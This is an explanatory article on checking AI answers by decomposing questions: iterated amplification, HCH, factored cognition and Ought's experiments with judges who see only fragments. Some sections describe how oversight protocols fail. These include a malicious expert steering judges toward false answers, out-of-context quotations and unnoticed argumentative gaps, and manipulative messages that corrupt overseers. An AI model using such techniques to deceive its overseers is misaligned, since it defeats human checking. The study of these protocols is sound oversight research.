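# Breaking a judged question into sub-questions so that a human needs to read only a small part

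## What it means to judge an answer in pieces

Judging an answer in pieces is a way to check work that is too long or too technical for any one person to check whole. Someone who knows the subject splits the question into smaller questions, answers each of them, and splits again any that are still too big. Different people then check different pieces, and a rule or another person combines their verdicts into one verdict on the original answer. Researchers in AI safety have developed such protocols since the late 2010s because they expect AI systems to give answers that people will rely on but that no human could produce or fully follow.

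AI can already write code faster than people can review it, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large multinational company. Using AI to help with review was not associated with less trouble keeping up. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) start from the same premise about overseeing AI in general, that each new model generation gives human overseers longer and more complex outputs to evaluate.

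### A small tree

In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained the idea with the question of where to go on holiday. It breaks into questions about climate, the price of flights and the state of one's passport. Suppose a traveller asks, "Where should I go in the first week of November?" This is the root question. A better-informed helper, the expert, replies "Go to Tenerife", which is the root claim, and backs it with four sub-answers. Each is a subclaim, a statement that can be true or false (the details are invented):

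- Tenerife in early November has the weather the traveller likes.
- A return flight costs less than the traveller's limit of £300.
- The traveller's passport is valid for the whole trip.
- The traveller has that week off work.

The expert puts two quotations under the subclaim about flights. One is an airline's offer of the return trip for £240, and the other is a line from the traveller's message, "no more than £300 for the flight". The other three subclaims have their own quotations.

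A step is a claim together with the subclaims or quotations directly beneath it, and each judge sees only one step. The judge of the root claim reads "Go to Tenerife" and the four subclaims, five sentences in all, and never sees the airline's page. The judge of the flight subclaim reads that subclaim and its two quotations, and doesn't need to know that someone is choosing between destinations. The context limit is the most that a judge may read. The depth is the number of levels of support beneath the root claim, which is two in this example.

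### True parts and a false whole

The verdict on Tenerife is sound only if each sub-answer is right and the sub-answers together support the answer above them. All four subclaims may be true and Tenerife may still be bad advice, because the subclaims show only that the trip is possible. None of them compares Tenerife with anywhere else, and the traveller may have spent last November there. If judges under a protocol check only whether each subclaim is true, they can all be right and the overall verdict can still be wrong.

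In probabilities, write C for the root claim and S for "all the subclaims are true". Then

P(C) ≥ P(C | S) × P(S).

If each of the four subclaims independently has a 95% chance of being true, then P(S), the probability that all four are true, is about 0.81. If the judge of the root claim thinks it is only 60% likely even when all four are true, the argument guarantees only that the root claim has a probability of at least about 0.49. Checking the subclaims more carefully can raise P(S), but not the 60%, which already assumes that they are true.

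The non-profit research organisation Ought split the judging into separate questions when it tested claims about film reviews (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, 2020). Some participants had to suppose that every subclaim was true and say how likely the root claim then was. Others saw a single subclaim with quotations from the review and said how likely the subclaim was, given those quotations.

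Judges who are asked whether subclaims support a claim can still miss that the support is lacking. One root claim in the experiment held that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism and its charged reception, and expressed excitement that the film was spreading despite the ban. In fact, the reviewer was pleased to see the film's artistic take on history spread. Judges overlooked the leap from the subclaims to the root claim. The person writing rebuttals couldn't point it out either, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that something was absent from it.

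### How large a tree gets

If every question splits into four sub-questions, for three levels, the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 questions. A judge at any question that splits reads only five short texts, which are the answer to that question and the four sub-answers offered in its support. At fifty words per text, the judge reads 250 of the tree's 4,250 words. With six levels, the tree has 5,461 questions, and the judge still reads 250 words.

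Splitting a question takes more total reading than giving the whole answer to one patient reader, because judges read nearly every sub-answer twice, once as a claim to check and once as support for the claim above. It also creates more chances for error. If 85 judges each have a one in a hundred chance of making a mistake, independently, the chance that none of them does is about 43%. Splitting is worthwhile when no single reader, however patient, could take in the whole answer, or when something cheaper than a person can do most of the work. One way to save labour is debate, in which two models argue and a human checks a piece on which they disagree. An older proposal is to train a model on the pieces.

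### Iterated amplification, HCH and factored cognition

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification. A person receives a question and thinks of a useful sub-question, which a copy of the current model answers. After repeating this a fixed number of times, the person uses the sub-answers to answer the original question. The model then learns to predict that final answer directly from the question. Since the person with several copies of the model should do a little better than the model alone, the model improves, and the improved model becomes the assistant in the next round. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the work. By the end, if all goes well, the model approximates a very large team of people. The trainers then discard the tree of sub-questions, and the finished model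 may reach its answers in a different way.

Their example of a real task is comparing two designs for a public transit system. The sub-questions are which design is more useful, what each costs and what could go wrong. The first of these splits into further questions about routes, capacity, delays and so on. The person who combines the answers makes the value judgements this requires, such as which risks a city should accept.

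Christiano and colleagues ran much more modest experiments, using five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, the model has to say where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle σ. The program uses the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) to split this into two questions: where the item is after k shuffles, and where that position leads after k more. With such an identity, right sub-answers guarantee a right answer, so the problem that misled the judges of the film review cannot arise. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. This is a real result about training, but as Christiano and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

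A decomposition doesn't have to be as reliable for training as it does for checking. In training, the sub-answers only have to help a little. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from them. Someone who has to accept or reject a finished answer needs more than that, because one missing step can make the answer false however helpful the rest was.

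HCH, which stands recursively for "humans consulting HCH", is the ideal behind iterated amplification. As Barnes explained it to Filan, one model of a good answer is the answer a person would give if they could ask copies of themselves sub-questions, and those copies could ask further copies, and so on. In the holiday case, one copy looks up flights, another climates, and another travel restrictions. Nobody can build this; it is a target for trained models to approximate. The hope is that a tree made entirely of people trying to help gives trustworthy answers, but this is an assumption, and it requires at least some discipline from those people. If a person passes the question down unchanged, their copies will do the same, and nobody will ever work on it.

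The question of factored cognition is whether trees of this kind can do hard thinking at all. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes and a computer, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, which makes 10,100 helpers, and so on. The factored cognition hypothesis is that many workers who each have little context can do hard thinking together, and that very little would be beyond them. Factored evaluation applies the same idea to checking an answer instead of producing one.

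The hypothesis remains unproven. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that current protocols assume a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, while in hard research experts will still disagree about some subtasks. Decomposition would still be useful if each subtask were easier to judge than the whole, but according to the same paper, it is an open question how far that holds for AI alignment research. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls decomposition a core strategy for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but finds only limited empirical validation of the frameworks in this area.

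### Why keep the judge's context small

One reason to judge an answer in pieces is to save time. A person cannot read a hundred-page design document for every question about it. Christiano and colleagues hope that the person can instead split a question without reading the document, and keep splitting until each piece depends on one isolated fact.

Small tasks also make better training material. The only concrete way Ought knows of to turn thinking into training data is to record people deliberating through explicit actions in narrow contexts. Learning to split tasks may also take far less data than learning from correct answers. For the 2018 puzzles, learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while learning to split the puzzles took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that did the splitting, though messier tasks would need far more.

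The third reason is manipulation, which requires a much tighter limit. Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification, makes this argument in *Universality and security amplification*. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a cooperative agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work. Ten copies of the same person offer no protection, because an argument that persuades one will persuade them all. But a group can divide a message so that no member sees all of it.

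Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a broad random procedure for generating questions produces Q. A long, peculiar message has a tiny µ and so a high k. Some message is the simplest that would corrupt one person. If a group can break every question at least as complex as that message into pieces less complex than it, the pieces are safe, and corrupting the group takes a more elaborate attack than corrupting a member. Groups built out of groups should be even harder to attack. Splitting a question makes it simpler when the pieces could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did it happen?" might belong to an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano is sure that this measure of complexity is not the right one and expects a better one to replace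 it.

He would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ possible messages to contain no attack, partly because a team could search for attacks on about that scale, but quite unsafe with 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ falls between the number of seven-word and eight-word phrases. A person whose input is limited this tightly is a low-bandwidth overseer. The judge who read five sentences about Tenerife is far outside that limit, so this argument does not show that a protocol with such judges is safe.

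Looser limits may still help somewhat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that limiting an AI's throughput in conversation reduced its persuasiveness to human levels, and that the number of claims per conversation predicted persuasion by both humans and AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the most persuasive models were also those whose number of claims rose most when they were prompted to supply information. Neither study had people check the steps of an argument. In the 2026 experiment, the limit also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were, so it seems to have reduced how much information they got.

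Christiano accepts a drawback of this kind. Someone who translates French well may be unable to explain how, and can only do it by reading the whole sentence. Under his proposal no translator sees the whole sentence, so translation gets worse. After enough rounds the overseer knows no French and can only suggest using a dictionary. Harmless pieces can also combine into something harmful. A group might ask "What does the user want?", receive some representation of the user's values, and then ask which behaviour is best according to it. Each question looks harmless, but together they make the system optimise its behaviour for a representation that may be wrong.

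### Who does what

Any such protocol involves decomposing the question, answering the pieces, judging them and combining the results. The proposals described so far assign these four jobs differently.

| | Decomposes | Answers | Judges | Combines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues propose it | a person | copies of the model | the same person, informally | the same person |
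| Their 2018 experiments | a hand-written program, then a model imitating it | copies of the model | no separate judge | the program, then its imitator |
| HCH | each person in the tree | copies of that person | the person who asked | the person who asked |
| Ought's film-review claims | an expert | the same expert | participants who each see one step | the weakest-link rule, which accepts the root claim only if every step passes |

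How far a judge can trust a decomposition depends heavily on whether the person who made it also wants the answer to pass. In HCH, everyone is trying to help, so a bad split is an honest mistake. But an expert who earned a commission on trips to Tenerife would leave out any sub-question about Madeira, and a judge who saw only the four subclaims would have to think of Madeira unprompted to notice the omission.

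## Ought's first experiments with people who see only a fragment

Ought tested factored cognition on people because the machine-learning systems of the time couldn't do open-ended reasoning. It needed software that showed each worker one question and hid the rest of the tree, and by July 2018 contractors had written two prototypes. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built Mosaic, a web app for creating and editing trees of questions and answers. Ben Weinstein-Raun built Patchwork, a command-line program intended to work out the foundations for a better Mosaic. By then, Ought had run only informal trials in which one person worked through a whole tree (Ought 2018). These trials are weak evidence about how isolated workers would do, because someone who has just read the root question still remembers it when answering a sub-question.

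### Workspaces and pointers

Both programs divide the work into workspaces. Each workspace holds one question and the sub-questions the worker has asked about it. Ought's *Patchwork* also has a scratchpad for notes, and gives the worker four actions: ask a sub-question, rewrite the scratchpad, open a pointer, or reply.

A pointer is a reference to a text, like a link to a web page. Without pointers, a question would have to contain all the material it was about. Nobody could ask why a character in a novel crashed a car, because the novel wouldn't fit. A closed pointer shows only a label, such as $a1 for the answer to the worker's first sub-question. When the worker opens it, the text appears beside the label.

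Suppose the question is "What is the population of the birthplace of the author of *Frankenstein*?" The worker can ask three sub-questions in a row:

- "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" The answer will have the label $a1.
- "What is the birthplace of $a1?" The answer will have the label $a2.
- "What is the population of $a2?" The answer will have the label $a3.

The worker can ask all three sub-questions before anyone has answered the first, then open only $a3 and reply with the number. The worker never learns that the author is Mary Shelley or that the place is London. Whoever gets the second sub-question has to open the pointer to the author's name, and looks up Mary Shelley's birthplace without knowing why.

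Leaving a pointer closed keeps the worker's context small, but it also stops the worker from catching mistakes. If the first answer wrongly came back as "Percy Shelley", a worker who opened it might notice. Otherwise, the worker would end up with the population of the wrong place. Similarly, when a helper gives up, the words "I can't answer that question" can go into the next question as if they were a name or a number.

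Patchwork also stores what people do. If a workspace is identical to an earlier one, the program repeats the earlier action without a person looking at it. Derek Elkins, who wrote a successor called Affable, tried this on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Ought reported in December 2018 that after he had worked through two small expressions, the stored steps were enough to evaluate all later expressions automatically. So a few human actions can be enough to complete a very large tree, at least when somebody already knows a procedure for the problem.

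### Ninety seconds per workspace

Late in 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions using Mosaic. Each had seven to ten participants, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Six of the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Every session except the last had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

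The groups solved only a few of the questions. One person needs five to ten minutes for such a question, but Ought found that the groups needed at least one to two hours. Ought believed that participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It also thought that the sessions had probably not reached the hard part of factored cognition, and found the work so far "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, agreed that the trials had been small, that the participants already knew the research behind them, and that larger trials were necessary.

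The sessions led to two changes in the software. The 90-second limit had made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer a limit on text, for example 400 characters into and out of each workspace. It also introduced "oracles", participants with all the background information and unlimited time, who directly answer the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. Oracles let a tree finish sooner, but any success then depends partly on the experimenters correctly guessing which branches are easy.

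### Ten minutes per programmer

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment that did not use trees, based on an idea of Buck Shlegeris's. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how programmers took turns working on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require both mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of two or more positive integers.

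The first player saw only the puzzle, and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player got the puzzle, the notes and the code, and also had ten minutes. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could check.

In total, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. Some of the relays may have failed only because they ran out of players. A slightly earlier count by Ought gives 281 attempts, or about seven ten-minute turns per puzzle, so the average puzzle got about 70 minutes of work. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Fifteen puzzles got fewer than five turns.

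In the longest relay, forty-one players spent almost seven hours on one puzzle and made substantial progress, but a mistake in one line of the code was still there when the last player finished. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and the ten-minute turns were too short for that. One player recalled sometimes needing the whole turn to read a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle.

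Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than the usual way of working on such puzzles. They did not rigorously compare relays with people working alone, and Goldhaber said later that he couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the puzzles, the teams or the software. A relay is also quite different from a tree, because each player has little time but may read the original puzzle and everything written so far.

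### A judge who may read 650 characters

In March 2019, Ought switched from producing answers in pieces to checking them in pieces. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one; a completed Sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to solve. If an expert or a model can already write a good answer, there's no need to rebuild it from small contributions. Ought had also found that producing an answer of any interesting complexity required an extremely large tree of sub-questions.

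In the new experiments, the root question might be what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thinks of an album. The judge may read at most 650 characters of the review, roughly a hundred words, so they can't read the whole thing. Two experts who have read it propose rival answers. One is honest, and the other tries to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. Either may describe the review falsely, but neither can misquote it or lie about where a quotation comes from.

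The judge can ask up to six questions before deciding. Both experts answer each question, again one honestly and one not, and a new judge with the same limits chooses between their answers. This judge can also ask questions, which go to further judges. A branch ends when a judge can choose without asking anything.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* works through an example about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. A judge who hasn't read the Wikipedia article about the project has to choose between two answers to whether it could have worked. The judge asks for the best argument that the first answer is better than the second, and then asks how strong that argument is. A second judge sees only the question about strength and two rival replies to it, and asks a sub-question in turn. Further down the tree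 of questions, a judge can answer a sub-question from a short piece of text. The results then go back up the tree until the first judge can pick an answer.

The hope is that a dishonest expert can't keep defending a false answer. The answer needs false sub-answers to support it, and those need more, until one conflicts with a quotation that a judge can read.

Ought had not shown by October 2019 that this approach works reliably. It had expected participants to discover good questions by playing to win, but many of their strategies applied only to album reviews and the rules of the game. Some proposed strategies were more general, such as splitting each expert's answer into separate claims and demanding evidence for each. Another was to always ask the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then follow it. That shifts the hard thinking to the experts, but another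 judge then has to tell the honest expert's procedure from the malicious one's. Ought considered none of the strategies sufficient on its own.

Participants also made ordinary mistakes. If a judge misread a question, the malicious expert could win without arguing well. Ought's first remedy was to give the same work to several people and let them vote, which multiplies the labour.

The experiments already took too much labour. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on one tree for over two months, through 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments, and never reached a verdict on the root question. Six questions with six more beneath each make 42, so the rules allowed far larger trees. Ought therefore tried a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree on a single path down the tree and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. Participants can finish such a tree,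 but the verdict depends on the honest expert choosing a path that exposes the false answer.

Ought later tested single steps of arguments about film reviews. It ended its factored-evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, then turned to tools built on language models. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, staff recalled that choosing a task had been about as hard as choosing a mechanism. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the task or the mechanism was at fault.

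### Why critics expected this

Some critics of factored cognition thought the failures were predictable. Companies have strong financial reasons to divide thinking work well, yet they often do it badly, even when their staff are honest and trying to help. A business owner who knows no law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants, will usually draft a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer. Assembly lines show that some work can be split up, but an AI safety method that relies on decomposition has to split nearly every problem, and then split the pieces. A single piece that nobody can split may be enough to make the method fail.

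An engineer with experience of design teams made a similar argument. The best fix for a laser problem is sometimes to change an algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappears once someone realises that the customer needs something slightly different. People find these solutions because they understand much of one another's work, and a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would not have that understanding.

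The relays had mixed results. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, Goldhaber and Evans found that players in three attempts quickly built on earlier work and got the right answer. The strongest argument against the relays depends on a player's recollection that progress rarely accumulated, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

A different objection applies even if everyone in the tree is capable and honest. A person who thinks about a problem for a hundred years and a worker who has one hour and a large tree of helpers both break the problem into sub-questions. But the person with a hundred years can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, using each answer to ask a better question, while the worker can do this only a few times.

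A simple model shows why this might matter. Suppose each answer multiplies a thinker's understanding by 1 + c, so that t answers multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. With c = 0.5, a worker who gets ten excellent answers from helpers multiplies their understanding by about 58. Someone thinking alone might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, so that c = 0.0005. They overtake the worker after about 8,100 questions, and after 20,000 questions they have multiplied their understanding by about 22,000.

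If this is right, adding more levels to the tree doesn't help beyond a certain point. Some problems are too hard for the worker at the top to understand in an hour, even when every helper's answer is perfect. The worker could ask a helper "What should I ask next?", but finding the right question may be most of the difficulty. The growth rule is an assumption based on examples and introspection, not measurement.

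Helpers must also put what they have learned into words. A thousand hours of work may give a group an intuition that its written answer can't convey. A helper may discover something vital to the root question and leave it out because it has little to do with the question they were given.

This objection is much weaker when someone who already understands the problem writes the decomposition. In the album-review experiment, the experts understood the problem but the judge had to think of the questions, so the objection still partly applied.

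### Larger trees, and what would settle the matter

Defenders of factored cognition reply that small groups in short sessions can't test the theory. If each worker can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or roughly 10³⁰. Ought's two-month tree had 42 sub-questions. Ought had always expected that larger trees would require automation and stored answers.

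One defender had also predicted, before anyone played, that ten-minute relays would struggle. They estimated that a puzzle one person might solve in about five hours would take a relay more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. Turns of 30 minutes seemed much more promising to them. If people who believe in factored cognition expected the relays to fail, the relays' failure is not strong evidence against it.

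The comparison with companies is also disputable. Copies of one model needn't have rival interests, and developers need to teach an elaborate way of working together to only one model. The critic who made the comparison accepts the point about teaching, but thinks researchers should then prioritise testing such methods on people. The critic finds the argument from size less persuasive, because organisations usually work worse as they grow. Honest workers can also spread errors. In an enormous tree, they can attend to only some of the messages sent up, and those that reach the top may be the most striking rather than the most accurate.

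The critic who compared the worker with the hundred-year thinker said they would change their mind if a tree of people solved something like the hardest exercise in a textbook, with nobody familiar with the material and nobody working for longer than 30 minutes. The critic put the chance that Ought would not manage this at 85%. A defender replied that they didn't expect a small number of people to manage it either, at least without additional tricks, but that iterated amplification could still work. The defender thought Ought had chosen tests in which success would be valuable but failure would not refute the theory.

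A more modest experiment could test both positions by giving the same problems to groups of one, ten and a hundred people, with 15 minutes for each person. The defender who relied on the size of the tree conceded that size is a reason for optimism only if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one when each member has the same 15 minutes. Such an improvement would count against the claim that coordination gets worse with size, while no improvement would leave little reason to expect more from 10³⁰ workers. Ought reported no such comparison from either the relays or the Mosaic sessions.

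## Checking claims about film reviews one step at a time

When its two-month tree produced no verdict, Ought decided to start again with much smaller trees. It also stopped relying on judges to think of good questions. William Saunders and Mati Roy had each proposed that the experts should write out a complete argument in advance, in a standard format, for other people to check. Ought's experiment on film reviews, published in January 2020, uses this approach.

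### Building the trees

An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a root claim about it, for example "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Ought wanted clear cases, so the expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert's opinion served as the correct answer. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert supported it with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review.

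A second expert, who had also read the review, wrote a rebuttal to each step using only quotations. The rebuttal could show that a claim had no basis in the text or that a supporting quotation was taken out of context.

The experts did this for 51 reviews. Ought then showed each argument to judges at three depths:

- At depth 0, judges saw the root claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1, they saw the root claim, 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal.
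- At depth 2, some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims, and others saw a single subclaim with its quotations. Both groups also saw rebuttals.

Every judge gave a credence (a probability from 0% to 100%) and explained it in writing. A review might have 5,000 characters, so a judge with 400 characters of quotations saw about 8% of it. Ought regarded this limited view as the main difference from debate, where judges usually see the whole exchange before they pick a winner.

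Participants made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. Ought analysed the 49 trees in which every step had at least four judges. Experts thought 24 of the root claims were true and 25 were false. At depth 2, these trees had 207 steps, or 4.2 each on average, so a typical tree had a root claim and about three subclaims.

### From credences to a verdict

Several judges rated each step, and Ought used two settings, a percentile and a threshold, to turn their credences into a pass or a fail.

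The percentile reduces the credences for a step to one number. If four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile lies a quarter of the way along the list from lowest to highest. The four numbers have three gaps between them, so a quarter of the way along the list is three-quarters of the way across the first gap, which gives 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5%. The median is 25%. A low percentile therefore gives more weight to the judges who doubt the step.

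The threshold is the number that this result has to exceed. With a threshold of 50%, the step in the example fails.

Under the weakest-link rule, the root claim counts as true only if every step passes. If three steps in a tree score 80%, 75% and 70% and the fourth scores 17.5%, the root claim counts as false.

This strictness suited Ought, which cared most about avoiding false positives, meaning false claims that pass. But the weakest-link rule is exactly right only if every subclaim is necessary for the claim above it and the subclaims together are sufficient. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how far to trust an AI agent's work, requires a language model to split each claim into subclaims so that the claim is true exactly when all of them are. Ought's experts wrote subclaims that supported the root claim, which is a looser relationship. For example,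 a reviewer can be glad that a film's political message has spread without describing the film's reception as politically charged. If a tree includes the subclaim that the reviewer described it that way, and that subclaim is false, the rule rejects a root claim that may still be true.

Some rules are more lenient. *ToE* (2026), a fact-checking system, uses a language model to split a claim into two to four subclaims and weight each by importance, so a weak subclaim of little importance doesn't have to make the whole claim fail.

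### What the judges got right

Ought first checked that people couldn't guess which root claims were true. At depth 0, the median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly, which is no better than chance.

For each depth, Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right.

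| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The figures cover 51 trees at depths 0 and 1 but 49 at depth 2, so the columns are not perfectly comparable. The accuracy of 0.55 at depth 0 is only slightly above the 0.51 that rejecting every claim would have scored.

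Quotations helped. At depth 1, judges who had read less than a tenth of a review accepted nine true claims and only two false ones. The benefit of adding subclaims is much less clear. Judges at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1, and Ought says that its results don't show whether the two depths really differ. Judges of the root claim at depth 2 also had more to read, with up to 400 characters of subclaims instead of 200 characters of quotations, although some of the extra text was a standard template.

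Splitting claims into smaller pieces hasn't reliably helped machine fact-checkers either. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four facts and accepted a claim only if a document supported every fact. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and the results for specialised fact-checking models were mixed. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a claim improved results significantly only when each subclaim came with its own evidence. Ought's depth-2 trees met that condition, so a lack of separate evidence can't explain why they did so little better than depth-1 trees.

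### How much depends on the settings

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but found it unhelpful because the new experiment was too different. With thousands of possible combinations and only about fifty trees, some will look good by luck. Ought didn't report trying the ones it chose on new trees.

Other settings give much worse results for the same depth-2 judgments:

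| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Accepting every claim would give a precision of 0.49, so 0.60 is a small improvement.

The settings that worked best used the 1st percentile of the judges' credences and a threshold of 23%. With four to ten judges, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest credence that anyone gave, so a single very sceptical judge at any step was usually enough to reject the root claim. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average. If one judge in fifty gave a very low credence to a good step, perhaps by misreading it, about 52% of true claims would survive 32 judgments, and only 27% would survive 64. Getting more opinions would therefore make the method worse at recognising true claims. Ought did not keep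 the number of judges per step constant, so some trees had more potential vetoes than others.

Ought also used a measure that depends less on a single extreme judge. It calculated the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings for every step and took the lowest value in each tree. This value was below 25% in nine of the 25 trees with false root claims and in only one of the 24 with true ones. A step that about a quarter of its judges rate below 25% is therefore a good sign that the root claim is false, though most false claims had no such step. If Ought had rejected just the ten trees with such a step, its accuracy would have been 0.65, but it would have accepted 16 false claims.

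The way Ought made the trees also limits what the results can show. The same expert wrote the root claim and the argument for it, and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. These experts were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for. They may also have been worse at defending false claims than true ones, which would make their false claims easier to catch than a skilled deceiver's. Because there were few participants, some judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this through scheduling, and excluded judgments from people who said they had already seen too much.

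### Judges who disagree about a single step

Ought found that judges disagreed widely about the same step, though it had expected that combining several judgments would smooth out occasional mistakes. This is a serious problem for factored evaluation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts disagreement over some subtasks of hard research, but Ought's judges disagreed over a few sentences about a film.

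Judges also tended to believe claims too readily. For most steps, their average credence was above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim was false. Everyone found some of the true claims obviously true, but no false claim seemed obviously false to everyone. Averaging the judgments would therefore have let more false claims through. One likely reason for this bias is that judges see evidence chosen to make the claim look good and only a short rebuttal.

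Ought suspected its instructions weren't clear enough, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. People can agree more than this about small claims. Akhter and colleagues asked three doctoral students to label subclaims from Twitter rumours as true, false or unverified. On 300 subclaims with more than one annotator, their agreement score was 0.81, which with three labels means they agreed about 87% of the time. But these annotators could consult whole news articles, and could answer "unverified" when the evidence was insufficient. Either difference might explain the better agreement.

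The "unverified" label also matters because, as Akhter and colleagues found, abstaining does much less damage to the final verdict than a confident wrong answer when a model's verdicts on subclaims are unreliable. Ought's judges had no way to abstain. A judge who couldn't tell might answer 50%, which would count as a pass if the threshold were set at 23% and a fail if it were set at 69%.

### Quotations that mean something else in context

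To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted 12 true claims that failed and nine false claims that passed, although the precision it reports for these settings implies that eight false claims passed. Ought thought an unclear root claim was part of the problem for five of the true claims and three of the false ones, so not all of these are mistakes by the judges.

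Some false claims passed because a quotation was misleading. One root claim, simplified here, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with the reviewer's remarks that the "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and that the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer was calling adults in their twenties immature. A reader of the whole review could tell, partly because one of the activists is a college graduate, but a judge who saw only "kids" and "brats" could reasonably think of teenagers.

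Write S for the claim, q for the quotation and t for the full text. Ought describes cases like this as ones in which

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The second expert has to cause that drop with a 200-character rebuttal. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered across the review.

Scattered context is hard to quote because a rebuttal may have room for only part of it. A probability of 60% is odds of 3 to 2 in favour, and 10% is odds of 9 to 1 against, so to bring a reader from 60% to 10% or lower, the rest of the review has to cut the odds by a factor of at least 13.5. Suppose it contains four remarks that each independently halve the odds. Someone who reads all four goes from 60% to just under 9%. If only one fits in the rebuttal, the judge goes from 60% to 43%, and if two fit, to 27%. In both cases the judge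 ends up far more confident in the claim than a reader of the whole review would be, even though neither the second expert nor the judge has made a mistake.

### Missing evidence that nobody notices

A more common cause of false positives was a gap in the argument. Ought found that in eight of the nine cases, judges missed that the evidence didn't support some part of the claim. It also listed overly complex steps as a cause in eight cases, seven of which also had a gap in the argument.

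The claim about the film banned in China was one such case. Judges read that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited to see it spread, and they could easily assume that the politics caused the excitement.

The judge had everything needed to find this mistake, unlike the one about the activists. All four subclaims were on the screen, and none gave the reason for the excitement. Showing the judge more of the review might have helped, but so would a sentence from the second expert pointing out the gap, though the rules didn't allow one.

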